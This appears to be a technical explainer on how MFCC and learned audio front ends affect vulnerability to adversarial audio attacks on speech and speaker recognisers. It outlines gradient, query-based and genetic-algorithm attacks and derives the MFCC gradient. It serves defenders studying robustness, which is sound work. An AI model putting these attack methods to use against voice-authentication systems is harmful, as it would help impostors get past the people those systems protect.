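# Learned audio front ends and hand-engineered features such as MFCCs: vulnerability to adversarial input and what defenders can inspect

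## What does an audio front end do, and what does it mean to attack one?

An audio front end is the first stage of a system that transcribes speech, recognises speakers or classifies sounds. It converts a waveform, the sequence of air-pressure samples that makes up digital audio, into features, which are numbers that the rest of the system can use more easily. The rest of the system is called the back end and is now usually a neural network. The two parts can run on different devices. Under the European Telecommunications Standards Institute's standard *Distributed speech recognition; Front-end feature extraction algorithm; Compression algorithms* (2000), a mobile phone computes the features and sends them over a data link at 4,800 bits a second to a back end that recognises the speech.

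A front end can be a fixed procedure that engineers designed from what they knew about hearing and speech. The best-known such procedure produces mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. A front end can also be trainable, with its filters learned along with the rest of the network. For instance, the first layer of the SincNet network is a set of band-pass filters with learned cutoff frequencies.

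For a long time people chose between learned front ends and hand-engineered features based on accuracy and the computation required. The choice also matters for security, because an attacker can change a recording too slightly for a listener to notice and still make the network give a wrong answer. A defender therefore needs to know how easy a front end is to fool and how much of it can be inspected. A front end may well do better on one of these than the other. An engineer can read every step of the MFCC calculation, but that alone does not make a system built on it hard to attack.

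Research on adversarial inputs developed around images, where front ends are rarely an issue. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, points out that image classifiers almost always work directly on pixels, while audio classifiers often work on features that human experts coded by hand.

### The MFCC recipe

Davis and Mermelstein (1980), in *Comparison of Parametric Representations for Monosyllabic Word Recognition in Continuously Spoken Sentences*, set out the MFCC recipe in roughly its current form. J. S. Bridle and M. D. Brown had already used its core idea, taking cosine transforms of filter outputs, in 1974. Davis and Mermelstein wanted a representation that emphasized the information that helps distinguish speech sounds and dropped the rest. *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, a chapter of Daniel Jurafsky and James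 Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, explains most of the steps. ETSI specifies a full set of settings for audio at 16,000 samples a second, which can carry frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, half the sampling rate.

The first step is windowing. Speech changes all the time, but over a few hundredths of a second it holds roughly still, so the front end cuts the waveform into overlapping frames 25 ms long (400 samples) and starts a new one every 10 ms (160 samples). A frame with abrupt edges causes trouble in the frequency analysis that comes next. To soften the edges, the front end multiplies each frame by a Hamming window, which tapers at both ends:

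$$w[n] = 0.54 - 0.46\cos\left(\frac{2\pi n}{N-1}\right), \quad n = 0, \dots, N-1$$

Here N is 400. ETSI also filters the signal beforehand, subtracting 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample, which boosts the high frequencies.

A discrete Fourier transform then breaks each windowed frame x[n] into its component frequencies:

$$X[k] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n]\, e^{-j 2\pi k n / N}$$

Each X[k] is a complex number. Its size gives the strength of the k-th frequency and its angle gives the phase, meaning where in its cycle that frequency starts. The usual fast algorithm works on lengths that are powers of two, so ETSI pads the 400 samples with zeros to N = 512, which gives 257 distinct frequencies spaced 31.25 Hz apart. Repeating this for each frame gives the short-time Fourier transform (STFT).

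Next the front end takes the squared magnitude, P[k] = |X[k]|², which discards the phase. ETSI's standard uses the magnitude without squaring it. Small differences like this are common, so two research groups that both report using "MFCCs" may have computed slightly different features.

The mel filter bank comes after that. The mel scale is a scale of perceived pitch, on which equal steps sound equally far apart to a listener. A common formula for it is

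$$\text{mel}(f) = 1127 \ln\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right)$$

with f in hertz. The first 1,000 Hz take up 1,000 mels. The stretch from 7,000 to 8,000 Hz takes up only about 138. ETSI places 23 filters at equal distances on this scale between 64 Hz and 8,000 Hz, so the lowest filter is less than 200 Hz wide and the highest about 1,600 Hz. Each filter is a triangle. In the notation of lecture slides from Columbia University, where f(m) is the centre of filter m, the weight H_m[k] rises in a straight line from zero at f(m−1) to one at f(m) and falls back to zero at f(m+1). The energy in band m is the weighted sum

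$$E_m = \sum_k H_m[k]\, P[k]$$

The output no longer shows which exact frequency within a band the energy came from. This blurring is slight at low frequencies, where the resonances that distinguish vowels lie, and heavy at high frequencies, as in human hearing.

The front end then takes a logarithm, L_m = ln E_m. People notice small changes in a quiet sound more readily than in a loud one, and the logarithm imitates this. It also makes the features less sensitive to how close the speaker stands to the microphone. Doubling the amplitude of a recording multiplies every E_m by four, which adds the same constant, ln 4 (about 1.39), to every L_m. Pure silence would make E_m zero, which has no logarithm, so ETSI sets a floor of −50 on L_m.

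Last, a cosine transform runs across the M log energies of a frame, as if they were themselves a short signal:

$$c_n = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} L_m \cos\left(\frac{\pi n}{M}\left(m + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

The coefficient c₀ is the sum of the log energies. c₁ compares the low bands with the high ones, and each further coefficient measures finer variation across the bands. Since every cosine with n above zero sums to zero over the bands, a change in overall volume affects only c₀, as long as no band is at the floor. The front end keeps only the first 13 coefficients, c₀ to c₁₂.

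Truncation is meant to keep the shape of the vocal tract and drop most of the pitch. In voiced speech, the throat, tongue and lips filter a buzz from the vocal folds. The filter's shape determines which vowel a listener hears, while the buzz mostly carries pitch. In the log spectrum, the filter appears as a few broad humps and the buzz as a fine, regular ripple. The low coefficients of the cepstrum (the spectrum of the log spectrum) capture the humps but little of the ripple.

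### One second of sound

A one-second clip at 16 kHz has 16,000 samples. The first frame uses samples 1 to 400, and each later frame starts 160 samples after the previous one, so the clip has 1 + ⌊(16,000 − 400)/160⌋ = 98 complete frames. The last 80 samples are left out unless the software pads the clip. With 13 coefficients per frame, the front end reduces the 16,000 samples to 1,274 numbers.

| Stage | Numbers for one second | What the stage drops |
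|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 16,000 | |
| Windowed frames | 98 × 400 = 39,200 | The last 80 samples |
| Power spectrum | 98 × 257 = 25,186 | Phase |
| Log-mel energies, 23 bands | 98 × 23 = 2,254 | Fine frequency detail, above all at high frequencies |
| MFCCs, 13 per frame | 98 × 13 = 1,274 | Fine ripple across the bands, including most of the pitch |

The overlap between frames increases the amount of data at first. The mel filter bank then accounts for most of the reduction, shrinking the data by a factor of about eleven, and the final truncation removes less than half of what remains. Many systems then append each coefficient's rate of change and the rate at which that changes, for a total of 39 numbers per frame. These extra numbers are computed from the existing coefficients, so they don't restore any information that the earlier steps discarded.

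Davis and Mermelstein tested MFCCs by having two men read sentences containing 52 one-syllable words and matching each spoken word against stored templates. With ten MFCCs every 6.4 ms, and with templates and test words from different recording sessions, the system recognised 96.5% of one man's words and 95.0% of the other's. With ten coefficients computed the same way from a linear frequency scale, it recognised 94.7% and 87.6%. They attributed the advantage to the mel scale's suppression of insignificant variation in the higher bands. Here "insignificant" meant not useful for telling words like "pool" and "fool" apart in a quiet room with a good microphone, when nobody was trying to fool the recogniser.

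### Log-mel features

A front end that stops after the logarithm produces log-mel features. MFCCs add only the cosine transform and truncation, both of which deep learning has largely abandoned. MFCCs tend to be uncorrelated, whereas energies in neighbouring bands rise and fall together. Older statistical recognisers worked better with uncorrelated inputs, but deep networks can use the correlations. Log-mel features therefore do as well as MFCCs or better in speech recognition and keyword spotting, according to *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (2021), an overview of systems that listen for particular words. *Deep Learning for Audio Signal Processing* (2019), another review, calls the cosine transform unnecessary or unwanted for deep models because it removes information and destroys the spatial layout in which nearby numbers stand for nearby frequencies.

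Log-mel front ends also tend to use more bands. One second of sound gives 7,840 numbers at 80 bands and 12,544 at 128 bands, the latter about ten times the MFCC count. *Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes current recognisers as starting from either log-mel features, as OpenAI's Whisper does, or the raw waveform. An experiment that compares a learned front end with MFCCs is therefore using an older baseline, and its result may not carry over to log-mel features.

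### What counts as an attack

We can write the whole system as f(x) = b(φ(x)), where x is the waveform, φ the front end and b the back end. An adversarial perturbation is a small signal δ, chosen so that f(x + δ) is wrong although x + δ sounds much like x. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this as an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes the input but not the trained model.

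To find δ, the attacker solves an optimisation problem. In the form that Abdullah and colleagues describe, it is to choose δ so as to minimise

$$\ell(f(x+\delta),\, y) + c\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

where ℓ measures how far the model's output is from an answer y that the attacker wants, and the constant c sets the price of a louder perturbation. This is a targeted attack. The attacker might want a particular command in the transcript, or might want a voice-login system to accept a stranger as one particular customer. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do, so the attacker pushes the output away from the correct answer instead of towards a chosen one. Forcing a chosen sentence out of a recogniser is a far taller order than spoiling a transcript. For a system with only two possible answers the distinction disappears.

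How the attacker searches depends on access. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients, the rates at which the loss changes as each sample of the waveform changes. The simplest such method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(f(x), y)\right)$$

This is the untargeted version, with y now the correct answer. Every sample moves by the same tiny amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. To a first approximation, the loss then grows by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. A second of audio contributes 16,000 terms to that sum, so changes too small to notice individually can add up to a different answer. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) reports that an early attack of this type cut a speaker-verification network's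 accuracy from 85.5% to 37.5% and raised the share of impostors it let in from 4.88% to 94.63%. Stronger methods take many small steps. All of these attacks use the gradient with respect to the waveform, which has to pass back through the front end φ as well as b.

In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's weights or gradients and typically learns about the model by sending it inputs and observing the outputs. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging one input value up and then down and comparing the two scores. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) describe this technique in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*. They call attacks that use confidence scores grey-box and reserve "black-box" for attackers who see only the final label; NIST's description of query access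 covers both. Repeating the estimate for every value in a one-second waveform takes 32,000 queries for a single gradient, so practical black-box attacks need a way to use fewer queries.

### Success rate and loudness

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants, or any wrong answer if the attack is untargeted. (Papers often shorten it to ASR, which is also the usual abbreviation for automatic speech recognition.) Researchers count it in different ways. In *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2025), it is the proportion of 90 trials in which the transcript matched the target exactly. In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024), it is the proportion of ten commands for which at least one adversarial recording works. Suppose each recording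 has a one-in-five chance of working, independently of the others, and the attacker makes ten per command. The success rate is then about 20% if counted by recording and about 89% if counted by command. The rate also depends on how the audio reaches the model. The survey of voice authentication reports one white-box attack that succeeded 98% of the time when the researchers fed the audio file straight to the model, and 50% when they played it through the air.

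A success rate means little without the size of the perturbation. The usual measure in audio is the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\lVert x \rVert_2^2}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared samples of the original sound, and the denominator is the same sum for the perturbation. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the original's average (root-mean-square) amplitude is 10 to the power SNR/20 times the perturbation's. In 16-bit audio, where samples are whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, speech might have an average amplitude of 3,000. A perturbation would then average 300 at 20 dB, 30 at 40 dB, and 3 at 60 dB, which is close to the smallest change the format can store.

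Some papers report ε instead of the SNR. The single-step attack above changes every sample by exactly ε, so the SNR is 20 log₁₀(A/ε), where A is the speech's average amplitude. In other attacks, ε is the most that any sample can change, so the true SNR may be higher than this formula gives.

SNR is a rough guide to what people hear. It depends only on total energy, so a hiss in a silent pause gets the same SNR as an equally strong hiss under a loud vowel, where it is much harder to notice. It also weights all frequencies equally, although the ear is more sensitive to some than to others.

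## How do learned front ends move filtering into the network?

The MFCC computation usually runs as a separate program, and the network receives only its output. But almost every step is a weighted sum, which a neural network layer also computes, so an engineer can build the steps into the network as its first few layers. If the weights in those layers stay fixed, the features are the same as before. Some designs keep them fixed, some let training change two cutoff frequencies per filter, and some let it change every weight.

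### The STFT as a convolution

A convolutional layer slides a short list of weights, called a filter, along the waveform. At each stop it multiplies the weights by the samples underneath and adds up the products. For a filter h of length L that moves S samples at a time, the output at stop t is

$$y[t] = \sum_{n=0}^{L-1} h[n]\, x[St + n]$$

(A convolution in the strict sense reverses the filter first, but most deep learning software skips this, and it makes no difference to what the layer can compute.)

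The Fourier transform of a windowed frame has the same form. Splitting the complex exponential into a cosine and a sine, and folding the Hamming window w into the weights, gives two filters for each frequency k:

$$c_k[n] = w[n]\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{512}\right), \qquad s_k[n] = -w[n]\sin\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{512}\right)$$

With L = 400 and S = 160, the outputs of these two filters are exactly the real and imaginary parts of X[k] for each successive frame, and the sum of their squares is the power P[k]. The 257 frequencies in ETSI's settings need 514 filters, or 205,600 weights. The mel filter bank is a multiplication by a table of 23 × 257 weights, most of them zero, and the final cosine transform is a multiplication by a table of 13 × 23. Every step except the squaring and the logarithm is a weighted sum.

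Cheuk, Anderson and colleagues (2019) built the software library *nnAudio* on this equivalence, mainly for speed, since graphics processors compute convolutions quickly. It took milliseconds to produce spectrograms that took a standard library seconds. The weights of its STFT layer are fixed by default, but users can make them trainable.

In *Learnable MFCCs for Speaker Verification*, Liu, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2021) took a working speaker-verification network and made one step of the MFCC computation trainable at a time (the window, the Fourier transform, the mel filter bank or the cosine transform), always starting from the standard values. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the system rejects genuine speakers as often as it accepts impostors. Training the Fourier transform lowered it from 4.64% to 4.33% on one test set, and training the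 window lowered it from 6.72% to 6.09% on a harder one. Training the mel filter bank raised the error rate on the first test set slightly, to 4.83%. When they also replaced any negative filter weight with a tiny positive one after every update, so that each filter still measured energy, the rate fell to 4.45%.

A more common variant keeps the STFT fixed and trains only the mel filter bank that follows it. In *Learnable Frequency Filters for Speech Feature Extraction in Speaker Verification* (2022), filters trained this way outperformed standard log-mel features. The improvement came mostly from changes in the filters' bandwidths, as their centre frequencies stayed close to the mel scale.

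### SincNet

SincNet computes no STFT at all. Ravanelli and Bengio (2018), in *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, gave their network a first layer that filters the waveform directly, with each filter restricted to a band-pass shape. The weights of a filter come from the formula

$$g[n] = 2f_2\,\text{sinc}(2\pi f_2 n) - 2f_1\,\text{sinc}(2\pi f_1 n), \qquad \text{sinc}(x) = \frac{\sin x}{x}$$

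n counts samples from the middle of the filter, and f₁ and f₂ are the lower and upper cutoff frequencies as fractions of the sampling rate. The first term passes everything below f₂, and subtracting the second, which passes everything below f₁, leaves the band in between. To pass 300 to 500 Hz in audio with 16,000 samples a second, f₁ is 0.01875 and f₂ is 0.03125, which makes the middle weight 2(f₂ − f₁) = 0.025. Training adjusts only f₁ and f₂. The layer uses |f₁| as the lower cutoff and f₁ + |f₂ − f₁| as the upper one, which stops the two from swapping places.

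A filter with perfectly sharp edges would have to be infinitely long, so Ravanelli and Bengio cut theirs off at 251 samples, about 16 ms. Cutting it off abruptly causes ripples inside the band and lets through some sound from outside it. To reduce both effects, they multiply the weights by a Hamming window, the same taper that the MFCC recipe applies to each frame, but this makes the filter's edges less steep. By the usual rule for Hamming windows, a filter of this length takes about 200 Hz to go from passing a sound to blocking it. The learned cutoffs are therefore nominal, and a band whose cutoffs are 50 Hz apart is much wider in practice.

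SincNet uses 80 of these filters, each 251 samples long. If training could set every weight, the layer would have 80 × 251 = 20,080 parameters. With two cutoffs per filter it has 160, and making the filters longer adds none. This reduction is small compared with the millions of weights in later layers, but it means the first layer can only learn band-pass filters.

The cutoffs start at the values of a mel filter bank or at random values, and training can then move them anywhere. The filtering step does not square the signal, take its logarithm or average it over a frame. Each filter produces a new waveform with a value for nearly every input sample, so 80 filters turn a 200 ms chunk of 3,200 samples into 80 × 2,950 = 236,000 numbers before the later layers begin to shrink it. MFCCs would summarise the same chunk in a few hundred numbers.

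### LEAF and per-channel energy normalisation

*LEAF* ("learnable audio frontend"; Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues, 2021) stays closer to the mel method. It makes all three steps of a log-mel front end trainable, namely filtering, averaging over time and compressing loudness.

The filters are Gabor filters, which are sine waves that fade in and out under a bell curve:

$$\varphi(t) = e^{i 2\pi \eta t}\, \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\, e^{-t^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

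Training sets the centre frequency η and the duration σ. A longer filter responds to a narrower band. The frequency response is also a bell curve, and no other shape gives a better compromise between precision in time and precision in frequency. The filter needs no separate window because it already fades out. Since the filter is complex, the layer uses a cosine and a sine version and adds the squares of their outputs, as in the STFT. The sum is the energy in the band at every sample.

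The next step averages that energy over 401 samples, again weighted by a bell curve, and keeps one value every 160 samples. The width of each averaging curve is trainable too. The output has the same dimensions as log-mel features, and before training it approximates a mel filter bank's output.

In place of the logarithm, LEAF has a version of per-channel energy normalisation, or PCEN. Wang, Getreuer and colleagues (2016), in *Trainable Frontend For Robust and Far-Field Keyword Spotting*, invented PCEN at Google for devices that listen for a command from across a room, where loudness varies a lot with distance. If F(t) is the energy of one channel in frame t, then

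$$\text{PCEN}(t) = \left(\frac{F(t)}{(\epsilon + M(t))^{\alpha}} + \delta\right)^{r} - \delta^{r}, \qquad M(t) = (1-s)\,M(t-1) + s\,F(t)$$

M is a running average of the channel's recent energy, and s sets how quickly older values fade from it. Dividing by M acts as an automatic volume control, and α sets its strength. The power r then compresses the result as the logarithm would, δ adjusts the compression for quiet sounds, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

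PCEN and a logarithm respond differently when a steady hum suddenly becomes 100 times as energetic and stays that way. *EfficientLEAF* (Schlüter and Gutenbrunner, 2022) starts training from α = 0.96 and s = 0.04. With these values, the average has barely reacted in the first louder frame, so the fraction in the formula jumps to about 21 times its original value. A second or so later, the average has caught up and the fraction has dropped to about 1.2 times its original value. A natural logarithm would rise by 4.6 and stay there. PCEN thus emphasises the beginnings of sounds and plays down constant background noise. It also makes a feature depend on earlier frames, unlike an MFCC computed from a single frame.

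LEAF learns two numbers per filter for the band, one for the averaging and four for PCEN. With 40 filters that comes to 280.

All of these filters stop changing when training ends. Zhang, Wickramasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?*, built a front end in which a small network adjusts the filters' sharpness frame by frame while the system is in use. They reported higher accuracy than LEAF on all eight of their datasets.

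### Free filters

The remaining designs let training set every weight. *Learning Filterbanks from Raw Speech for Phone Recognition* (Zeghidour, Usunier and colleagues, 2017) starts with 40 Gabor filters that approximate a mel filter bank, then lets training change them freely. Each filter has a real and an imaginary part of 400 weights, for 32,000 trainable weights in total. Nothing keeps the filters band-pass, so one filter can end up responding to several separate bands.

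Self-supervised speech models move even more of the filtering into the network. These large networks first learn from unlabelled recordings, for example by picking the true content of a hidden stretch of audio out of a set of decoys, and then learn a task such as transcription. In wav2vec 2.0, a widely used one, the audio first passes through seven convolutional layers with 512 channels each. *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR* (Vieting, Hilmes and colleagues, 2025) lists the sizes. The filters of the first layer are only 10 samples long and move 5 samples at a time, and later layers combine two or three neighbouring outputs of the layer before. As a result, each final output depends on 400 samples, or 25 ms, which is the same window length as in the MFCC recipe, and a new output arrives every 20 ms. Unlike the MFCC recipe, the seven layers have about 4.2 million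 weights.

A first-layer filter in wav2vec 2.0 is 10 samples long and covers 0.6 ms, which is far too short to pick out a narrow band. Any fine sorting by frequency has to come from several layers combined, with nonlinear steps in between. Plotting the first layer therefore shows a defender much less about which bands the network takes in than the same plot does for SincNet.

| Front end | What training sets | Learned numbers |
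|---|---|---|
| STFT and mel filter bank as fixed layers | Nothing | 0 |
| Fixed STFT, trained mel filter bank (ETSI's sizes) | Every weight in the mel table | 5,911 |
| SincNet, 80 filters | Two cutoffs per filter | 160 |
| LEAF, 40 filters | Band, averaging and PCEN | 280 |
| Free filters started from mel, 40 complex filters | Every filter weight | 32,000 |
| Input layers of wav2vec 2.0 | Every weight in seven layers | About 4.2 million |

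### Accuracy when nobody is attacking

The argument for learned filters is that engineers designed the mel scale around human hearing, and nobody has shown that it is the best choice for a machine built for one task. The measured gains from learned filters are small, and some disappear under closer examination.

Ravanelli and Bengio compared speaker identification on two collections of recordings. On the smaller, TIMIT, SincNet misidentified 0.85% of sentences, a network on log-mel features 0.86%, and a network with free filters 1.65%. On the larger, LibriSpeech, where they trained on 12 to 15 seconds of speech per person, the error rates were 0.96% for SincNet, 1.00% for free filters and 1.55% for log-mel features. MFCCs had the highest error rate on LibriSpeech, 2.02%, but they were used with a different type of back end, so that figure does not isolate the effect of the front end.

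The 2017 experiment on free filters shows how much the starting point can matter. Zeghidour, Usunier and their colleagues trained the same network to recognise phones, the individual sounds of speech, in TIMIT:

| Front end | Phone error rate |
|---|---|
| Standard log-mel features | 20.6% |
| Filters imitating mel, kept fixed | 21.8% |
| Filters imitating mel, then trained | 20.3% |
| Filters started at random, then trained | 31.7% |

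Training improved the imitation by 1.5 points, but it ended up only 0.3 points ahead of the original. With a deeper network, the two tied at 18.1%. Starting from random filters made the result eleven points worse, which suggests that TIMIT is too small for a network to learn a good filter bank from scratch. This gap can disappear with more data. On 960 hours of LibriSpeech, Vieting, Hilmes and their colleagues got the same test results from a random start as from filters modelled on the ear.

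Most of LEAF's improvement over log-mel features came from replacing the logarithm with PCEN, which also works with ordinary mel filters. Over eight tasks, from birdsong detection to language identification, LEAF averaged 76.9% accuracy, compared with 73.9% for log-mel features and 73.1% for SincNet. Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues also tested other combinations of filters and compression. Fixed mel filters and LEAF's filters both reached 76.4% when followed by the same PCEN. With a plain logarithm, LEAF's filters scored 74.6%, 0.7 points above mel filters.

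Schlüter and Gutenbrunner then repeated the comparison on six tasks, using a better training schedule that raised the accuracy of every front end. They also added a faster version of LEAF that replaces PCEN with a simpler compression, and used the same kind of compression with their fixed mel filters. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Task | LEAF | Faster LEAF | Fixed mel filters |
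|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 95.1 | 95.2 | 95.1 |
| Language | 91.5 | 86.6 | 85.6 |
| Emotion | 50.2 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Musical instrument | 69.2 | 71.7 | 72.1 |
| Musical pitch | 92.2 | 92.4 | 91.9 |
| Bird species | 42.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |
| *Clips processed per second in training* | *250* | *9,251* | *85,367* |

They concluded that no front end had a clear advantage. LEAF's large lead on the language task is doubtful, since the fixed filters were ahead on that task's validation recordings, 79.8% to 74.2%. The faster version beat fixed filters on five of the six tasks, but mostly by about a point. Its lead on the bird task was three points, but the fixed filters' score there varied by about two points from run to run. They also noticed that training barely moved the filters.

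In speech recognition, learned front ends have usually been less accurate than log-mel features. In *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Vieting, Kannen and colleagues (2025) traced much of the gap to overfitting, in which the network fits its training recordings too closely and does worse on new ones. They trained on 311 hours of telephone calls, using 150 unconstrained filters initialized at random. The word error rate on the test set was 12.4% with the learned front end and 11.5% with log-mel features.

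Two changes to training nearly removed the difference. The first was to speed up or slow down each recording at random without altering its pitch. The second was to adapt SpecAugment, a standard method that hides random blocks of time and frequency during training so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Neighbouring log-mel channels are close in frequency, but learned filters come out in arbitrary order, so hiding learned channels 20 to 27 removes no particular part of the spectrum. Vieting, Kannen and their colleagues therefore computed an STFT, blanked out parts of it, and turned the rest back into a waveform before it reached the front end. With both changes the learned front end reached 11.3%, against 11.2% for the best log-mel system, which had also benefited from the changes in speed.

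That result may not hold everywhere. In the other 2025 study, on LibriSpeech, log-mel features still had the lowest error on the harder test recordings, at 5.6% against 5.9% to 6.3% for four learned front ends. However, Vieting, Hilmes and their colleagues had not tuned the speed changes this time. Either way, the differences are small enough that a designer with a good security reason to pick one kind of front end would usually lose little accuracy.

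### Front ends in use

Most speech recognisers still use fixed filters. Vieting and colleagues call log-mel features arguably the most common input for speech recognition today. One reason is training time, which learned front ends increased by between 6% and 106% in the LibriSpeech study. Large pre-trained audio models vary more in their input. Zhang and colleagues list wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM as working from the waveform, and the Audio Spectrogram Transformer as working from spectral features.

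Front ends for small devices sometimes combine fixed and learned processing. *EdgeSpot* (2026), a compact keyword spotter, applies a trained PCEN layer to mel energies. All channels share the same settings, so the front end has only four trainable parameters.

Detectors of synthetic speech have moved furthest from hand-engineered features. They protect voice-login systems and listeners from speech that a computer generated or converted from another voice. Researchers in this field call each speech generator an "attack", which is different from an adversarial perturbation. Cuccovillo, Wang and colleagues (2026) review the field in *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection*. They describe an older family of detectors built on SincNet's filters and a newer one built on self-supervised models, which they consider the state of the art.

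RawNet2 was the first of the older family. Tak, Patino and colleagues adapted it from a speaker-verification network in *End-to-End Anti-Spoofing with RawNet2* (2020). It passes about four seconds of waveform (64,000 samples) through 128 sinc filters of length 129. The result goes through six residual blocks, each a group of convolutional layers with a shortcut around it, and then a recurrent layer that summarises the whole clip. The network has two outputs, one for genuine speech and one for spoofed speech.

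Tak and colleagues used fixed filters in their RawNet2 spoofing detector. The training data contained only six kinds of spoofed speech, and the network overfitted when training set the filter cutoffs. They tried three layouts: mel spacing, inverted mel spacing (narrow bands at high frequencies instead of low) and even spacing. None beat a simpler detector based on cepstral coefficients over the whole test set. But the evenly spaced version did much better than that detector on the voice-conversion system that had defeated most earlier detectors, with a cost score of 0.18 against 0.35, where lower is better. This version of RawNet2 takes raw waveforms but has a hand-designed front end, so an experiment that uses it as the "learned" side of a comparison does not test a learned front end.

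*AASIST* (Jung, Heo and colleagues, 2021) reuses most of that design. It feeds about four seconds of waveform to 70 sinc filters and treats the output as an image, like a spectrogram, with one row per filter. Six residual blocks process the image. The network then builds two graphs, one with nodes for frequency regions and one with nodes for moments in time, and learns which nodes to compare. Its best run had an equal error rate of 0.83%, the lowest then reported for a single system on that benchmark, with only 297,000 parameters. Jung and colleagues do not state whether training changes the cutoffs of the sinc filters.

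The name AASIST now covers more than one front end. The 2024 ASVspoof 5 detection challenge used AASIST with its original kind of front end, a RawNet2-style encoder that reads the waveform, as a baseline, according to *Augmentation through Laundering Attacks for Audio Spoof Detection* (2024). Other researchers replaced the sinc filters with XLS-R, a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on 128 languages, and Cuccovillo and colleagues report that this improved accuracy and performance on unfamiliar recordings. *Two Views, One Truth* (2025) uses AASIST only as a classifier behind a mix of spectral and self-supervised features, and *SpAArSIST* (2026) describes it as a back end for a self-supervised encoder. Two results for "AASIST" under attack may therefore concern front ends that differ by millions of weights. Sinc filters are still in use, though Maciejko (2026), in *Audio Spoof Detection with GaborNet*,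 tests LEAF-style Gabor filters as a replacement for them in RawNet2 and a related detector, because a truncated sinc filter lets in sound from outside its band.

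## Does computing MFCCs outside the network stop gradient-based attacks?

Computing MFCCs outside the network does not stop gradient-based attacks, although some researchers thought in early 2018 that it might. White-box attacks need gradients that reach the waveform. When a separate program computes the MFCCs, the network's gradients stop at the features, because training doesn't require gradients beyond that point. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) wrote in *Did you hear that?* that the spectrogram and MFCC steps were not differentiable and that there was no efficient way to compute a gradient through them.

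Alzantot and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. It starts with many copies of a clip, each with different random noise, and runs them through the model. It favours the copies that score highest for the target word, mixes pairs of them, adds a little more noise and repeats, up to 500 times. They attacked a small keyword recogniser with 90% accuracy on words such as "yes" and "stop". They tried to turn each of 500 one-second clips into nine other words and succeeded in 87% of the 4,500 cases, with a median time of 37 seconds. When they accepted any wrong answer, they always succeeded. The noise changed only the lower eight of each sample's 16 bits, so no sample moved by more than 255 on a scale that runs to 32,767. Listeners who labelled the successful clips still chose the original word 89% of the time.

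So the model would have been easy to fool even if MFCCs had blocked every gradient, at least for an attacker who could see its confidence scores.

### The gradient of an MFCC

MFCCs do not block gradients. Every step of the recipe has a derivative except at isolated points, and the chain rule multiplies these derivatives together. Suppose the back end has already supplied ∂ℓ/∂c_i, the rate at which the loss changes with each coefficient. If x[n] is sample n of one frame, before windowing, then

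$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x[n]} = \sum_{i=0}^{12} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c_i} \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} \cos\left(\frac{\pi i}{M}\left(m+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right) \frac{1}{E_m} \sum_{k=0}^{256} H_m[k]\; 2\,w[n]\,\text{Re}\left(X^*[k]\, e^{-j2\pi kn/512}\right)$$

The last factor is the rate at which the power at frequency k changes with sample n. (X* is X with the sign of its imaginary part flipped.) The mel weights H_m[k] add these rates up within each band, 1/E_m is the derivative of the logarithm, and the cosines come from the final transform. Making a frame 1% louder should raise every log energy by about 0.02, because energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, and the formula gives the same result. With 23 bands, c₀ rises by 0.46 and the other coefficients do not change.

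Most samples lie in two or three overlapping frames, so the attacker adds up each frame's contribution to the gradient. ETSI's initial filter is a weighted sum, and its derivative is just as simple.

*HASP* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2018) used this chain of derivatives to protect phone users' privacy by adding noise to their speech so that unwanted recognisers transcribe it wrongly. The noise pushes the MFCCs towards zero, so the software needs the front end's derivatives but no recogniser's weights. DeepSpeech, a well-known open-source recogniser, had an average word error rate of about 85% on the altered speech.

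The gradient can fail at a few points in the calculation. ETSI uses the magnitude |X[k]|, which, unlike its square, has no derivative at zero. The factor 1/E_m grows without limit as a band falls silent. ETSI also sets a floor of −50 on the log energies, below which the feature stops changing and its gradient is zero. But a log energy of −50 is an energy of about 2 × 10⁻²², which in practice means digital silence. A tiny constant added before the root or logarithm, or faint noise in the recording, avoids all of these problems.

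Rounding has a zero gradient almost everywhere. A 16-bit file stores whole numbers, so moving a sample from 100.1 to 100.2 doesn't change the stored value. An attacker can treat the samples as continuous during the search and round them at the end, which moves each one by at most half a unit. This matters little for a perturbation that averages 30 units, but more for one that averages 3.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech

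Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech computed MFCCs and passed them to a recurrent network, which reads a recording frame by frame and keeps a running memory. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) wrote the MFCC step in differentiable form and followed the gradient from the loss, through the network and the MFCCs, to the individual audio samples. Alzantot and colleagues called this impractical in the same month.

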